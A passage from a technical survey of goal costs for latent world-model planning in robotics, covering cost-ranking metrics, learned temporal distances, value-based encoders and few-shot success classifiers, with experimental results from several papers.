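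The remedies that worked were consistent with this diagnosis. Jia and colleagues added action sequences from similar demonstrations to the planner's final candidates and selected among them with the usual cost. This raised successes on 96 PushT tasks from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM, but made little difference on Metaworld. There, averaging the demonstrated actions without using the world model solved 127 of 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among the demonstrations.

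More candidates can also do harm, because the candidate with the lowest predicted cost is often one whose cost the model has underestimated. Suppose that N candidates are equally good and that their predicted costs contain independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. The lowest predicted cost is then below the true cost by about σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 3.8σ for 1,200. The larger search would find a lower predicted cost without improving the robot's performance.

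It helps to record both the predicted cost and the true cost of each plan as the search proceeds. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) did this for DINO-WM on a wall task and for LeWorldModel on Cube and in the two-room maze, executing the current plan after each of 30 rounds of search. A longer search could end in a plan with a low predicted cost but a high true cost. None of the scores tested, including the predicted cost, reliably distinguished these failures from successes.

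### Checking how the cost ranks plans

Running the whole planner with a simulator takes a lot of computation. A test that takes less is to check whether the cost function ranks a single set of candidates correctly. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, call this property *decision-metric alignment* and propose two ways to measure it.

The first is *Plan-Real Spearman*, the rank correlation between the planner's cost for each action sequence and the distance left to the goal state after the sequence is carried out in the simulator. They drew 64 random sequences for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, computed the correlation for each pair, and averaged the results.

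The second, *CEM-stage Spearman*, repeats the comparison as the search narrows, using random candidates in the first round, the population halfway through, and the 30 elites at the end. A cost may easily separate a push in the right direction from one in the wrong direction but fail to rank two good pushes correctly.

Wang and colleagues also worked out when the ranking is sure to be right. Suppose the encoder stretches true distances by a factor of at least μ and at most L, and the prediction error is at most ε. A candidate at true distance cᵢ from the goal is certain to score better than one at distance cⱼ if

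μcⱼ > Lcᵢ + 2ε

With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, a candidate at distance 3 from the goal is guaranteed to rank ahead of only those farther than 7. The guarantee is weak when the encoder stretches some distances much more than others, when predictions are poor, or when the candidates are nearly equally far from the goal, as they become late in the search.

Several versions of LeWorldModel were tested on PushT after a single pass through the training data. One also learned to infer the action from two consecutive latents. Another, DA-LeWM, also learned to infer the action from the current latent and the goal latent. The planner used squared latent distance in every case.

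| Version | Random plans | First round | Halfway | Elites | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.280 | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 | 49.3% |
| With action inference | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.261 | −0.089 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.412 | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 | 92.7% |

Linear probes hardly distinguished these versions, whose scores for the state and the actions differed by at most 0.03. The ranking measure separated ordinary LeWorldModel from the other two, but it didn't explain why DA-LeWM succeeded much more often than the version with action inference alone, because their correlations were almost equal. Each version was trained only once. With ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, not far above the 96% that Maes and colleagues published for LeWorldModel.

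The near-zero correlations among the elites are less serious than they look, because the order of the elites doesn't affect the plan, and if all 30 are about equally good there is little to rank. But such low correlations do mean that the cost can't guide the last refinements. On Reacher, LeWorldModel's correlation among the elites was higher, at 0.220.

The simulator's measure of distance can also be misleading. For PushT, Wang and colleagues combined the positions of the pusher and block, the block's angle and the pusher's velocity without weighting them. Positions are in pixels and the angle is in radians, so an error of 20 degrees in the block's angle, the limit for success, adds less to the distance than an error of one pixel in its position.

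*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out another weakness of rank correlation, which is that it covers every candidate, while CEM uses only the elites, the candidates with the lowest cost. A cost could order hundreds of bad candidates correctly and still select failures as the elites. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, one version of a model had a correlation of 0.88 and another 0.84, yet the first succeeded 7.8 percentage points less often. The plain model's correlation was about zero, so the test could identify a useless cost but couldn't tell which of two good ones was better.

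Min and colleagues measured how close the elites, the candidates selected by the search, actually came to the goal. They also scored each candidate twice, once on its predicted outcome and once on its actual outcome, which separates prediction errors from faults in the distance without running a new search. For LeWorldModel, using the actual outcomes raised the rank correlation from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher and from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT, so prediction errors accounted for much of the shortfall on these tasks. The 30 best candidates by predicted outcome and the 30 best by actual outcome shared about three or four members on average, where chance would give three. But these candidates came from the last round of a search, so they were already similar to each other.

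### Contact and other limits

On Cube, the correlations in Min and colleagues' test were close to zero for all five families of world model tested, even with the actual outcomes. Exact predictions still helped You and colleagues' planner on Cube. The two results are compatible because the planner with exact predictions ran its own search from the first round and could find candidates missing from Min and colleagues' fixed set.

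Cube is also awkward to measure. Most random movements never touch the cube, so it ends up in the same place and the true costs are tied. Wang and colleagues found that 63 of the 64 candidates were tied in some sets, and they decided not to report a rank correlation for the task. *PhyLatent* (2026) instead examines individual Cube failures by restoring the simulator to the moment of the decision and comparing each candidate's predicted cost with the cost of its actual outcome.

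With the graph cost and exact predictions, You and colleagues' planner still failed on 26 of 100 Cube pairs and 64 of 100 PushT pairs at an offset of 100. They suspect that contact is the problem. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift it. If the encoder gives the two states neighbouring latents, the graph will treat them as nearly equivalent. The graph also treats every link as equally easy to travel in both directions, but a pusher can move a block into a corner and be unable to pull it out. The search may also contribute to the failures, since You and colleagues tested a larger search only with squared distance.

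The graph can also fail in the maze if it contains a link through the wall. You and colleagues trained the world model three times and built three graphs for each. One of the nine graphs had two such links. At an offset of 75, the planner succeeded on 69% of pairs with that graph, compared with 93% to 98% with the others. It succeeded on only 16% of the pairs whose route to the goal used one of these links. Using half as many nodes or twice as many neighbours also produced links through the wall and reduced success to about 70%. Such links are easy to see on a map of a maze but would be much harder to spot in a task with a robot arm.

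All these experiments ran in simulation, and You and colleagues took their start and goal images from the world model's training recordings. They don't know how well the graph cost would work for a goal unlike anything in the graph. Most of the tests would also be difficult on a real robot, because nobody can copy the state of the real world and try 300 actions from it.

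## Learning a distance that counts steps to the goal

The graph cost from You et al. replaces the straight-line distance between two latents with the length of a route between them. A network can also learn to estimate this length directly, in steps. An estimate of the number of steps from one state to another is called a *temporal distance*, or in some papers a functional or dynamical distance.

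Let the *temporal distance* D(s, g) be the smallest number of steps the robot needs to get from state s to state g. If every step before arrival gives a reward of −1, the highest total reward the robot can achieve is −D(s, g). In reinforcement learning, this total is called the *goal-conditioned value function*, so methods for learning value functions can also learn temporal distances.

### Walls, one-way trips and detours

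A robot moves 1 cm per step on a floor divided by a thin wall. The goal is 7 cm to the right of the wall, and the only doorway is 24 cm along the wall from the point nearest the goal. Candidate A ends 7 cm to the left of the wall, directly opposite the goal. Candidate C ends on the goal's side, 30 cm from the goal with nothing in between.

A is 14 cm from the goal in a straight line and C is 30 cm away, so a planner that minimizes straight-line distance chooses A. But from A the robot has to walk 25 cm to the doorway and another 25 cm to the goal, which takes 50 steps, compared with 30 steps from C.

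Temporal distance can also depend on direction. Pushing a block off a desk takes a few steps, but a pusher that only slides along the desktop can never bring it back. The norm of the difference between two latents can't express this, because it is the same in both directions.

Temporal distance does share one property with ordinary distance, the triangle inequality:

D(s, g) ≤ D(s, m) + D(m, g)

The triangle inequality holds because going through an intermediate state m is one way of getting to g. In the example, with m at the doorway, both sides equal 50. If a network estimated 25 steps for each half of the trip and 80 for the whole, at least one estimate would be wrong. Building the inequality into the network rules out such contradictions, so what the network learns about short trips also limits its estimates for long ones. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may be asymmetric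 is a *quasimetric*.

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, use a formula of this kind:

d(s, g) = ‖u(s) − u(g)‖ + maxₖ max(0, vₖ(s) − vₖ(g))

Here u and v are vectors of features that a network computes from the latent. The first term is the same in both directions. The second counts only features that are larger at the start than at the goal. If a feature in the second term is 0 when the block is on the desk and 40 when it is on the floor, it adds nothing to the distance from desk to floor and 40 to the distance back.

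### Learning by counting frames

The simplest way to learn temporal distance is to take frame i and a later frame j from the same recording and train a network to predict j − i from their latents. The frame numbers provide the labels, so no manual labeling is needed.

The recording shows that the robot can get from the first state to the second in j − i steps, so j − i is an upper limit on D. The two are equal only if the robot took a shortest route. If the robot makes the trip in 10 steps in one recording and 40 in another, a network trained on squared error will predict about 25.

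Demonstrations that are slower in some parts than in others can distort the ranking of candidates. If people hesitate over grasping an object but push it quickly, a route that involves a grasp looks longer than one that involves a push, even if the robot could do both equally fast. Demonstrations that are uniformly slow do no harm. At half speed, every distance doubles and the ranking stays the same.

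Random movement inflates distances much more. After n random steps of equal length, a robot has typically moved only about √n step lengths from where it started. Two frames recorded 100 steps apart may therefore show states that the robot could move between in 10 steps.

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these labels in the two-room maze. Across 100,000 pairs of frames, the gap between frames had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the length of the shortest path. Among pairs 76 to 100 frames apart, the correlation was only 0.20. Frame counts evidently distinguish near states from far ones quite well, but hardly help to rank the far ones.

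### Learning by Q-learning with relabelled goals

*Q-learning* can find shorter routes than any single recording contains. It estimates Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, set this up for images, three years before the VP² benchmark by the same first author. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the next image is the goal image, and the attempt ends there. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount γ, which is slightly below 1. For the best possible behaviour, this gives

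Q(s, a, g) = γᵈ, so that d = log Q / log γ

where d is the number of steps still needed after action a. If γ is 0.9, a value of 0.35 means about 10 more steps.

For every recorded action a that led from s to s′, training moves Q(s, a, g) towards 1 if s′ is the goal g, and otherwise towards γ times the highest value of Q(s′, a′, g) over all next actions a′.

This rule can join recordings. Suppose one recording goes from A to the doorway in 25 steps, and another goes from the doorway to the goal in 25 steps. No recording contains both A and the goal, so frame counting has no example of that pair. Q-learning first learns high values close to the goal, then passes them back one step at a time, through the doorway and along the first recording to A. When two recorded routes lead to the same goal, the maximum in the target favours the faster one.

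The recordings weren't aimed at any goal, so Tian and Nair's team added goals afterwards, which is known as *relabelling*. For some goals, they used a later frame from the same recording. With only these goals, the network would never be trained on a goal that the recording failed to reach, and would underestimate the distance to such goals. So they also used frames from other recordings in which the arm was in nearly the same pose. The objects were probably somewhere else in those frames, so the network had to use the objects' positions to tell the frames apart. This choice directly addresses the arm's dominance in pixel error.

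The maximum in Q-learning includes actions nobody recorded, whose estimated values may be badly wrong. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, used a variant called *implicit Q-learning*, which learns only from recorded steps. It penalizes an estimate more for being below its target than for being equally far above it (nine times as much with a weight of 0.9), so the estimate settles near the best recorded outcome. In an environment with an element of chance, this variant can rate a route too highly because it once succeeded by luck.

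No learning rule helps with places that the recordings missed. Li and colleagues trained a distance on states at least 95 pixels from the nearest doorway, and planning with it never succeeded. When half the states came from within 70 pixels of a doorway, planning succeeded every time. Both versions used true shortest-path lengths as labels, and even in the version that failed, about half of the training pairs lay on opposite sides of the wall. This wasn't enough without examples near a doorway. The test used a single trained world model.

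### An early robot system

The 2020 paper combined the Q-function with a video model in a system called MBOLD. The video model predicted the images that would follow each candidate action sequence, and the Q-function estimated how far the last predicted image was from the goal image. The robot used CEM to search over action sequences and replanned after every action.

In simulation, both networks learned from 10,000 recordings of random movements, each 30 steps long. Tian and colleagues trained five copies of the system and set 100 goals per task. The robot reached a given arm position 94.4% of the time. It pushed an object to its goal 55.2% of the time when the object was alone, and 44.8% when two others were present.

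When the robot instead chose its actions directly from the Q-function, without a video model, these figures fell to 31.8%, 19.2% and 15.6%. So a learned distance can be accurate enough to compare predicted outcomes but too imprecise to choose individual actions. Tian and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards may be part of the reason.

They also kept the video model and search fixed and changed only the distance. On all the pushing tasks, the Q-function did better than both frame counting and distance in the latents of an image-reconstruction network. Adding goals with a matching arm pose helped most on the hard versions, in which the robot had to push the object and then withdraw its arm. The drawback was that the robot matched its arm's own position less precisely.

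The next experiment used a real Franka arm to open and close a drawer, with networks trained on 1,000 existing recordings. MBOLD opened the drawer in 8 of 10 attempts and closed it in 7 of 10. A planner using pixel error opened it in 5 of 10 and closed it in none of 10. The difference in opening could be chance, but the difference in closing is much harder to attribute to chance. A plausible cause is that the planner can reduce pixel error by matching the arm's pose in the goal image without closing the drawer.

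### Replacing the cost and keeping the model

Work from 2026 applies the same idea to latent world models, mostly LeWorldModel. With the usual squared distance, LeWorldModel succeeds on 97.4% of the two-room tasks in Bai and Xiong's paper, 7.0% in Li and colleagues' and 14% in Singh's. These papers use different goal distances, step limits and trained copies of the model, so success rates can only be compared within a paper.

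Li and colleagues kept the encoder, predictor and search unchanged and trained a small network, or *head*, to estimate temporal distance from two latents. Its training label is the number of frames between the two states, so the head ignores direction. It is also not constrained to satisfy the triangle inequality.

The hard test consists of 100 pairs of start and goal whose shortest path is between 120 and 205 pixels. In half of the pairs, the start and goal are in the same room. The robot has 50 steps, enough for two plans. Averaged over three trained copies of LeWorldModel, success rose from 7.0% with squared distance to 96.7% with the temporal head. A head trained on shuffled labels never succeeded. The head that reached 96.7% was trained without the recordings used in the test, so memorizing test routes can't explain the gain. Including those recordings gave 97.0%. With PLDM as the world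 model, the temporal head raised success from 32.7% to 84.0%.

The head has to learn from pairs as far apart as the ones it will score. In a smaller test using the same number of training pairs, heads trained on gaps of any length succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 36.7% for heads trained only on gaps of up to 50 frames.

Squared distance failed even on most goals in the robot's own room, where the wall should matter less. Li et al. attribute this to the small weight it gives to position. A linear read-out can recover the robot's coordinates from two directions in the 192-dimensional latent space, but those directions contributed less than 1% of the squared distance between predicted and goal latents. On the smaller test, planning with only those two directions succeeded 90.8% of the time, and planning with the rest succeeded 1.7% of the time. You et al. instead attribute the failure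 to the latents lying on a curved surface, which squared distance cuts across. Both explanations could be right, since the latents may encode position linearly in a few directions and along a folded surface in the others.

The gains were smaller on PushT, where Li and colleagues trained the head on the true positions of the pusher and block and added its output to the squared distance. At a goal offset of 75 steps, success rose from 16.0% to 22.0%. The new objective ranked candidates much better, so the small gain suggests that prediction and contact were limiting success.

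Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, don't predict the number of steps at all. Since the planner only needs a ranking, they train on three frames from one recording, an anchor, a nearer frame and a farther one, with the loss

max(0, m + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far))

The loss is zero once the farther frame is at least m farther from the anchor than the nearer one. The distance d is the Euclidean distance between features that a small network computes from the latents, so it obeys the triangle inequality but is symmetric.

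On four simulated tasks, average success rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. It rose from 40.7% to 78.7% in a four-room maze, from 18.0% to 58.7% in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 40.0% to 51.3% on PushT. On Cube it rose from 32.0% to 63.3%, but the planner there also looked two steps ahead instead of four, which may account for some of the gain. When two states in the four-room maze were one planner step apart and both far from the goal, the learned distance still ranked them correctly only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for squared distance.

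Yu and Ye also tried scoring every predicted state in a plan instead of only the last one or two. This made little difference in the four-room maze, but success on Cube fell to 4.0%. Positioning the gripper for a grasp takes several steps during which the cube comes no closer to its goal. Adding up the scores of all the states penalizes a plan for those steps, even if its last state would score well on its own.

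### Singh's test in the two-room maze

Singh ran the comparison mentioned at the start, in which changing only the cost raised success from 26% to 98% on goals 100 steps away. The predictor was already accurate enough for the planner, which looked just 25 steps ahead. Even at 75 steps, the predictor's error was only 19% as large as the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

The new cost was again a small head trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, with the number of frames between them as the label. It averaged its estimates over both orders of the pair. Singh also tested a simpler fix, a linear read-out that converts each latent to a position in the maze. The cost is the straight-line distance between the predicted and goal positions.

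| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Extra cost across the wall | Goals reached, Singh's copy | Goals reached, released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 13 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Position read-out | 0.99 | 0% | 44 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Temporal head | 0.82 | +24% | 49 of 50 | 17 of 50 |

The correlations and wall costs come from Singh's own copy of the model. In that copy, the planner reached 98% of the goals with the temporal head and 88% with the position read-out, even though the read-out measured space almost perfectly and the temporal head did so less well.

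The wall seems to explain the difference. Singh compared pairs of states separated by the same straight-line distance, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. The temporal head's distance was 24% larger on average for pairs across the wall, while squared latent distance was slightly smaller for them. The read-out can't distinguish the two kinds of pairs. These measurements are stronger evidence for the explanation than the success rates, because the difference between 88% and 98% is only five goals.

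With the temporal head, the robot usually reached the goal in 24 to 49 steps. When Singh cut the limit from 150 steps to 50, the robot still reached 46 of 50 goals, compared with 10 using squared distance. The head also did not reduce success on short trips. For goals 25 steps away, the robot reached 49 of 50 with the head and 47 with squared distance.

### Encoded and imagined latents

On the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the ranking of the two repairs reversed, with the position read-out reaching 70% of the goals and the temporal head 34%. Both still beat squared distance.

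Singh's explanation starts with a difference between the head's inputs in training and in planning. In training, the head receives pairs of *encoded* latents, which the encoder computes from real images. In planning, it compares the encoded goal with an *imagined* latent, which comes from the predictor. If imagined latents drift away from those of real images, the head receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

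On Singh's copy, the drift barely affected the head's accuracy: its average error was 12.5 frames on encoded latents and 12.9 on imagined ones. On the released weights, whose predictor was less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 frames. When Singh trained a second head on imagined latents as well as encoded ones, the errors fell to 7.4 and 8.2 frames.

But this second head is the one that reached only 34% of the goals, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Its average error on imagined latents was lower than that of the head that reached 98% on Singh's copy. Singh suggests that a neural network extrapolates badly when the latents drift, whereas a linear read-out gets worse gradually.

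Another possibility is that the training examples covered too narrow a range of actions. The second head learned from latents that the predictor produced for recorded actions, but CEM also tries actions unlike any in the recordings and keeps those with the lowest cost. A head could be accurate on average and still be wrong about the candidates that CEM selects, but Singh's measurements don't test this.

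The mismatch doesn't always matter. Li and colleagues trained their heads only on encoded latents, and planning worked well with all three of their copies of LeWorldModel.

Singh's study has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one simple maze, with one training seed per model and 50 start-goal pairs per test. It gives good reason to check a learned cost on imagined latents before using it. It doesn't establish which cost is better in general, since their ranking reversed between the two sets of weights.

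### Retraining the latents

The other approach is to change the encoder so that the distance between two latents measures the number of steps between them. Destrade and colleagues trained the encoder with implicit Q-learning, so that the negative of this distance approximates the value function. In the best versions, they trained the encoder this way first and the predictor afterwards. They tested on a wall with a door, using recordings of either small or large movements, and on mazes whose layouts were not in the training data. The table gives success rates in percent.

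| Training of the encoder | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and anti-collapse terms | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Value function, ordinary distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value function, quasimetric | 71 | 96 | 63 |
| Value function, quasimetric, and prediction together | 61 | 85 | 43 |

The quasimetric helped even where trips take equally long in both directions, so it may work better partly because it is more flexible, not only because it can represent one-way trips. With 80 maze tasks, the gain from 54% to 63% is about seven mazes.

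Distances between far-apart states remained unreliable, partly because of the discount. With a cost of 1 per step, moving from d + 1 steps away to d steps away improves the value by γᵈ. If γ is 0.95, this improvement is 0.6 at 10 steps from the goal but only 0.006 at 100 steps, where a small error in the network can easily hide it.

Bai and Xiong trained LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor together with their asymmetric distance, mostly using the number of frames between states. They also pushed apart latents from different recordings, which sometimes separates states that are actually close. Planning with the learned distance raised success from 97.4% to 100.0% in the two-room maze and from 96.0% to 97.0% on Reacher. These gains are small because the baseline was already high.

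On PushT, planning with the learned distance succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for ordinary distance between the same retrained latents. This was despite the learned distance tracking the number of recorded steps more closely than latent distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79. Nearly all the failures came after the pusher had touched the block. Success on PushT depends on the block's exact position and angle, and small adjustments to these barely change the number of steps remaining. Using the learned distance far from the block and latent distance close to it gave 77.6%, still below latent distance alone.

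The retraining still helped. With ordinary latent distance as the planning objective, Bai and Xiong's model succeeded on 82.2% of Cube tasks, compared with 68.0% for the original LeWorldModel. On PushT, their model succeeded on 86.0% of tasks, compared with 83.6% for the original. These averages come from ten planning runs with a single trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the model were trained again.

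Bai and Xiong also trained a version with a symmetric distance. On PushT, the planning success rate fell from 69.3% to 55.3% with the learned cost and from 85.3% to 57.3% with latent distance. Latent distance is a symmetric cost in both versions, so the form of the distance used in training must have affected the latents themselves.

**Straighter paths.** Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, don't teach the encoder any step counts. They penalize bends in the path that a recording traces through latent space. If latents move along a straight line at a steady pace, the distance between two of them is proportional to the number of steps. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) writes the penalty as the average of

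1 − cos θₜ

where θₜ is the angle between one movement in latent space and the next. The circular corridor from earlier shows a possible weakness. Its path turns by 3.4 degrees per step, so the penalty is only 0.002 per step, although the two ends of the corridor nearly meet. Over planner steps of five movements each, the angle is 17 degrees and the penalty 0.04. How strongly the method discourages slow bends therefore depends on the time between the frames it compares.

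In Wang, Bounou and colleagues' experiments, straightening brought latent distance closer to distance along the surface of real states and made planning by gradient descent more stable and successful. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* added the penalty to LeWorldModel, with the clearest gains on Cube and in the two-room maze.

**Keeping what the success test measures.** *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) addresses a different problem, that the latents may not be precise enough. To succeed in a cube-stacking task, the robot's hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position, but a linear read-out from LeWorldModel's latents missed the hand's position by a median of 3.2 cm. Hara and Suzuki added a training loss that makes the quantities in the success test easy to read from both encoded and imagined latents. Training on the hand's position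 reduced the error to 0.14 cm. They discard the read-out after training and plan with the usual latent distance.

Over 2,000 trials per task, success rose 3.5 percentage points on PushT (from 91.5%) and 3.4 points on Cube (from 68.5%). Training on the wrong part of the success test can lower success. On the stacking task with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, training on the object's position alone lowered success by 7.7 points, while training on both hand and object raised it by 4.2. Hara and Suzuki trained each model once and left out mazes, where the difficulty is finding a route. Their method also needs recordings that include the true positions, which ordinary robot videos may lack.

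Mylonas and Spyropoulos, who mapped the misleading costs of two pretrained encoders, also propose a learned goal cost, trained with an expanding curriculum.

### What a better distance leaves unchanged

A perfectly learned D would give the exact number of steps the robot needs to reproduce everything in the goal image, including details the user doesn't care about.

In the earlier request for a cup in front of a plate, the plate may have moved to the right since the user took the goal picture. One candidate puts the cup in front of the plate where it now stands. This would satisfy the user, but moving both objects left to match the picture might take 40 more steps. Another candidate pushes the plate back to its old place and leaves the cup beside it, 15 steps from the pictured arrangement. A planner with a perfect temporal distance chooses the second candidate because it is closer to the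 picture, even though the cup is not in front of the plate.

The distance can also be zero when the task has failed, as with the loose lid that looks just like a tight one. A small nonzero distance doesn't show whether the task is done. When the distance is three steps, the task may be done with the arm in a slightly different pose, or the gripper may still be holding a cup it was supposed to put down.

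## Training a success classifier from examples

A success classifier is a network that takes an image and outputs the probability that it shows the task completed. The planner applies it to each predicted image and prefers candidates whose images get a high probability. Unlike a distance to a single goal image, a classifier can give a high score to any image with the cup in front of the plate, wherever the plate stands and whatever the arm is doing.

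In the earlier example of the moved plate, a good classifier would favour the candidate that puts the cup in front of the plate in its new position. A classifier can also represent goals that no single picture could, such as having the cup on either of two shelves.

Examples are hard to collect because image classifiers usually need many labelled pictures of both success and failure. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, argue that people can easily show a robot what success looks like but find it slow and unnatural to supply failures. Their classifier learns a new task from five pictures of success and takes its examples of failure from other tasks.

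### Learning from five pictures

The method uses *meta-learning*, which means training a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. Xie and colleagues photographed pairs of objects in many relative positions. Each task was one relative position, such as the first object to the left of the second. The same photograph could be a success for one task and a failure for another, so 5,490 images provided about 25 successes and 45 failures for each of 122 tasks. The arm was in a random position in every image, and about a third of the images contained unrelated objects, so neither the arm's position nor the presence of other objects reliably indicated success.

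Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training task and draw a few of its success images.
2. Adjust the network's parameters θ to fit those images.
3. Test the adjusted network on other images from the same task, including failures.
4. Change the original θ so that the errors in step 3 get smaller.

For a new task, the user supplies five success images, o₁ to o₅, and the network takes one gradient step:

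θ′ = θ − α ∇_θ Σₖ L(1, f(oₖ; θ))

Here f(o; θ) is the predicted probability of success for image o, α is the step size, and L(1, f) = −log f is the loss for an image labelled as a success. The classifier for the new task is f(o; θ′).

If the network learned only from successes, it could reduce its loss to zero by labeling every image a success. Meta-training discourages this because step 3 includes failures.

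A toy classifier shows how a training step on successes alone can lower the score of a failure. Its input is two numbers that describe each image. The first, r, is 1 if the cup is in front of the plate and −1 if it is behind. The second, x, is the plate's position, from −2 on the left to 2 on the right. The classifier's output is σ(w_r·r + w_x·x), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weights w_r and w_x start at zero, so every image scores 0.5.

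With α = 1, each success image adds half its r to w_r and half its x to w_x. If the plate is at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the five success images, the changes to w_x cancel out and w_r becomes 2.5. An image with the cup in front of the plate now scores 0.92, and one with the cup behind it scores 0.08, even though the user gave no examples of failure. During meta-training, the real network has to learn features that work like this.

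### Turning the probability into an objective

Xie and colleagues found that the raw probability worked reasonably well as a score, but that the network was sometimes confident about failures. A failure that the classifier scores as a success is a *false positive*. To reduce their effect, they set every probability below a threshold τ to zero. If p is the classifier's output, then

score = p if p ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

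The planner's cost is the negative of this score. They chose τ by testing different values on a separate set of tasks.

Ebert and colleagues point out that a classifier also requires less of the video model than marked points do, because the model has to predict images but not track where each pixel goes.

For a task with several parts, the user gives five pictures for each part. The planner uses the first classifier until it detects success, then switches to the second. Xie and colleagues used this method to arrange three objects. A false positive in the first stage would make the robot move on too early. The second classifier scores only the second part, so the robot can undo the first. If it has put a fork to the left of a plate and then moves the plate in front of a cup, the fork may no longer be beside it.

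### Twenty arrangements on a real robot

The main test used a Sawyer robot arm and an earlier version of Ebert and colleagues' planner. The 20 tasks used ten pairs of objects, none of which had appeared in training. The goal was to place one object in a specified direction from the other, out of eight compass directions. A task counted as a success if more than half of the object ended up in the correct position relative to the other.

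Xie and colleagues compared the classifier with pixel distance and with distance in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. For both distances, the planner used the same five success pictures as the classifier and measured the distance to the nearest one. The classifier's advantage therefore can't be due to having more pictures of the goal.

The robot succeeded substantially more often with the classifier than with either distance. Xie and colleagues give the rates only in a chart, but their failure analysis allows a rough estimate. They attribute about half of the failures on single arrangements to the planner or the video model, and conclude that at least 85% of the tasks were achievable with a suitable objective. If the planner and video model caused failures on about 15% of tasks, the classifier caused failures on about another 15%, and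 the success rate was near 70%, or 14 of 20 tasks.

They attributed a failure to the classifier if it scored a failed final image as a success or rejected a correct plan. They attributed all other failures to the planner, including plans that looked successful in the predicted video but failed in reality, so the planner category combines search and prediction failures. With only about six failures, the even split between classifier and planner is imprecise, but better classification alone would probably not have solved every task.

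Videos on the project's UC Berkeley website show how the distances went wrong. In one task, the robot pushed a blue bowl to its exact position in an example picture, but this didn't produce the right arrangement. In another, the planner using pixel distance moved the arm to its position in an example and completed the task by accident, so a success rate can make a distance look better than it is.

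Xie and colleagues also computed all three costs throughout a plan that completed its task. The two distances fell much less than the classifier's cost, even though every frame was closer to success than the one before.

The classifier failed most often when unfamiliar objects were nearby. Xie and colleagues say that more varied training images might help. Marked points are less vulnerable to this problem.

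### Rope shapes and navigation

In two simulated experiments, Xie and colleagues used the same scores to train policies instead of planning with a world model. In the first, a gripper had to arrange a string of beads in a given shape. In the training examples for each shape, the string varied in colour and position on the table, so only the shape stayed roughly the same. In the second, an agent in a three-dimensional game had to find and approach a particular object.

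| Score used for training | Rope: median error over 30 tasks | Navigation: success in 45 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 44.0% |
| Classifier from five examples | 0.27 | 77.8% |
| True rope position | 0.16 | not tested |

The rope error is the average distance between matching beads after shifting the two ropes to share a centre. The classifier halved the error compared with pixel distance, but training on the true position gave a lower error still. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the policy had learned to get high scores from the classifier without making the right shape.

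The navigation result is weaker evidence about learning new goals, because its target objects had already appeared in meta-training and only their combinations with other objects were new.

### When five examples fit more than one goal

Suppose all five pictures show the cup in front of the plate, but the plate is also on the right each time, at x = 1. Both weights in the toy classifier then become 2.5. An image with the cup in front of the plate and the plate on the left, at x = −1, scores 0.5, the same as an image with the cup behind the plate and the plate on the right. Because the pictures fit both "cup in front of plate" and "plate on the right", the classifier can't rank the outcome the user wants above the other.

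Meta-training can resolve this ambiguity if the new task resembles the training tasks. If absolute position never mattered in those tasks, the network may learn to scale that feature down to a tenth. The cup in front of a plate on the left then scores 0.92. But a user who did want the plate on the right could have supplied the same five pictures, and the classifier would ignore the plate's position.

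The simplest remedy is to collect more varied examples. Suppose an image has ten irrelevant features, each taking one of two values at random. The chance that a particular feature is the same in all five pictures is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the ten is the same in all five is about 48%. With ten pictures, the latter falls to about 2%. Varying the pictures deliberately works better than leaving it to chance, but the user has to notice what needs varying, and someone who moves the plate each time may still take every picture in the same afternoon light.

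A well-chosen failure can clarify the goal faster. One picture with the cup behind a plate on the right, labelled as a failure, rules out "plate on the right" as the whole goal. *RoboReward* (2026), which trains a general model to score robot videos, creates such failures from recordings of successes by pairing some with the wrong task description and ending others before the task is finished. A recording that stops while the gripper is still holding the cup is a failure that looks very similar to a success.

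### No guidance far from the goal

In a classifier's training data, every failure has the label zero, whether the cup is a centimetre from the right place or at the far end of the table. The classifier may still give the nearer miss a higher probability, but its training doesn't require this, and after thresholding both usually score exactly zero.

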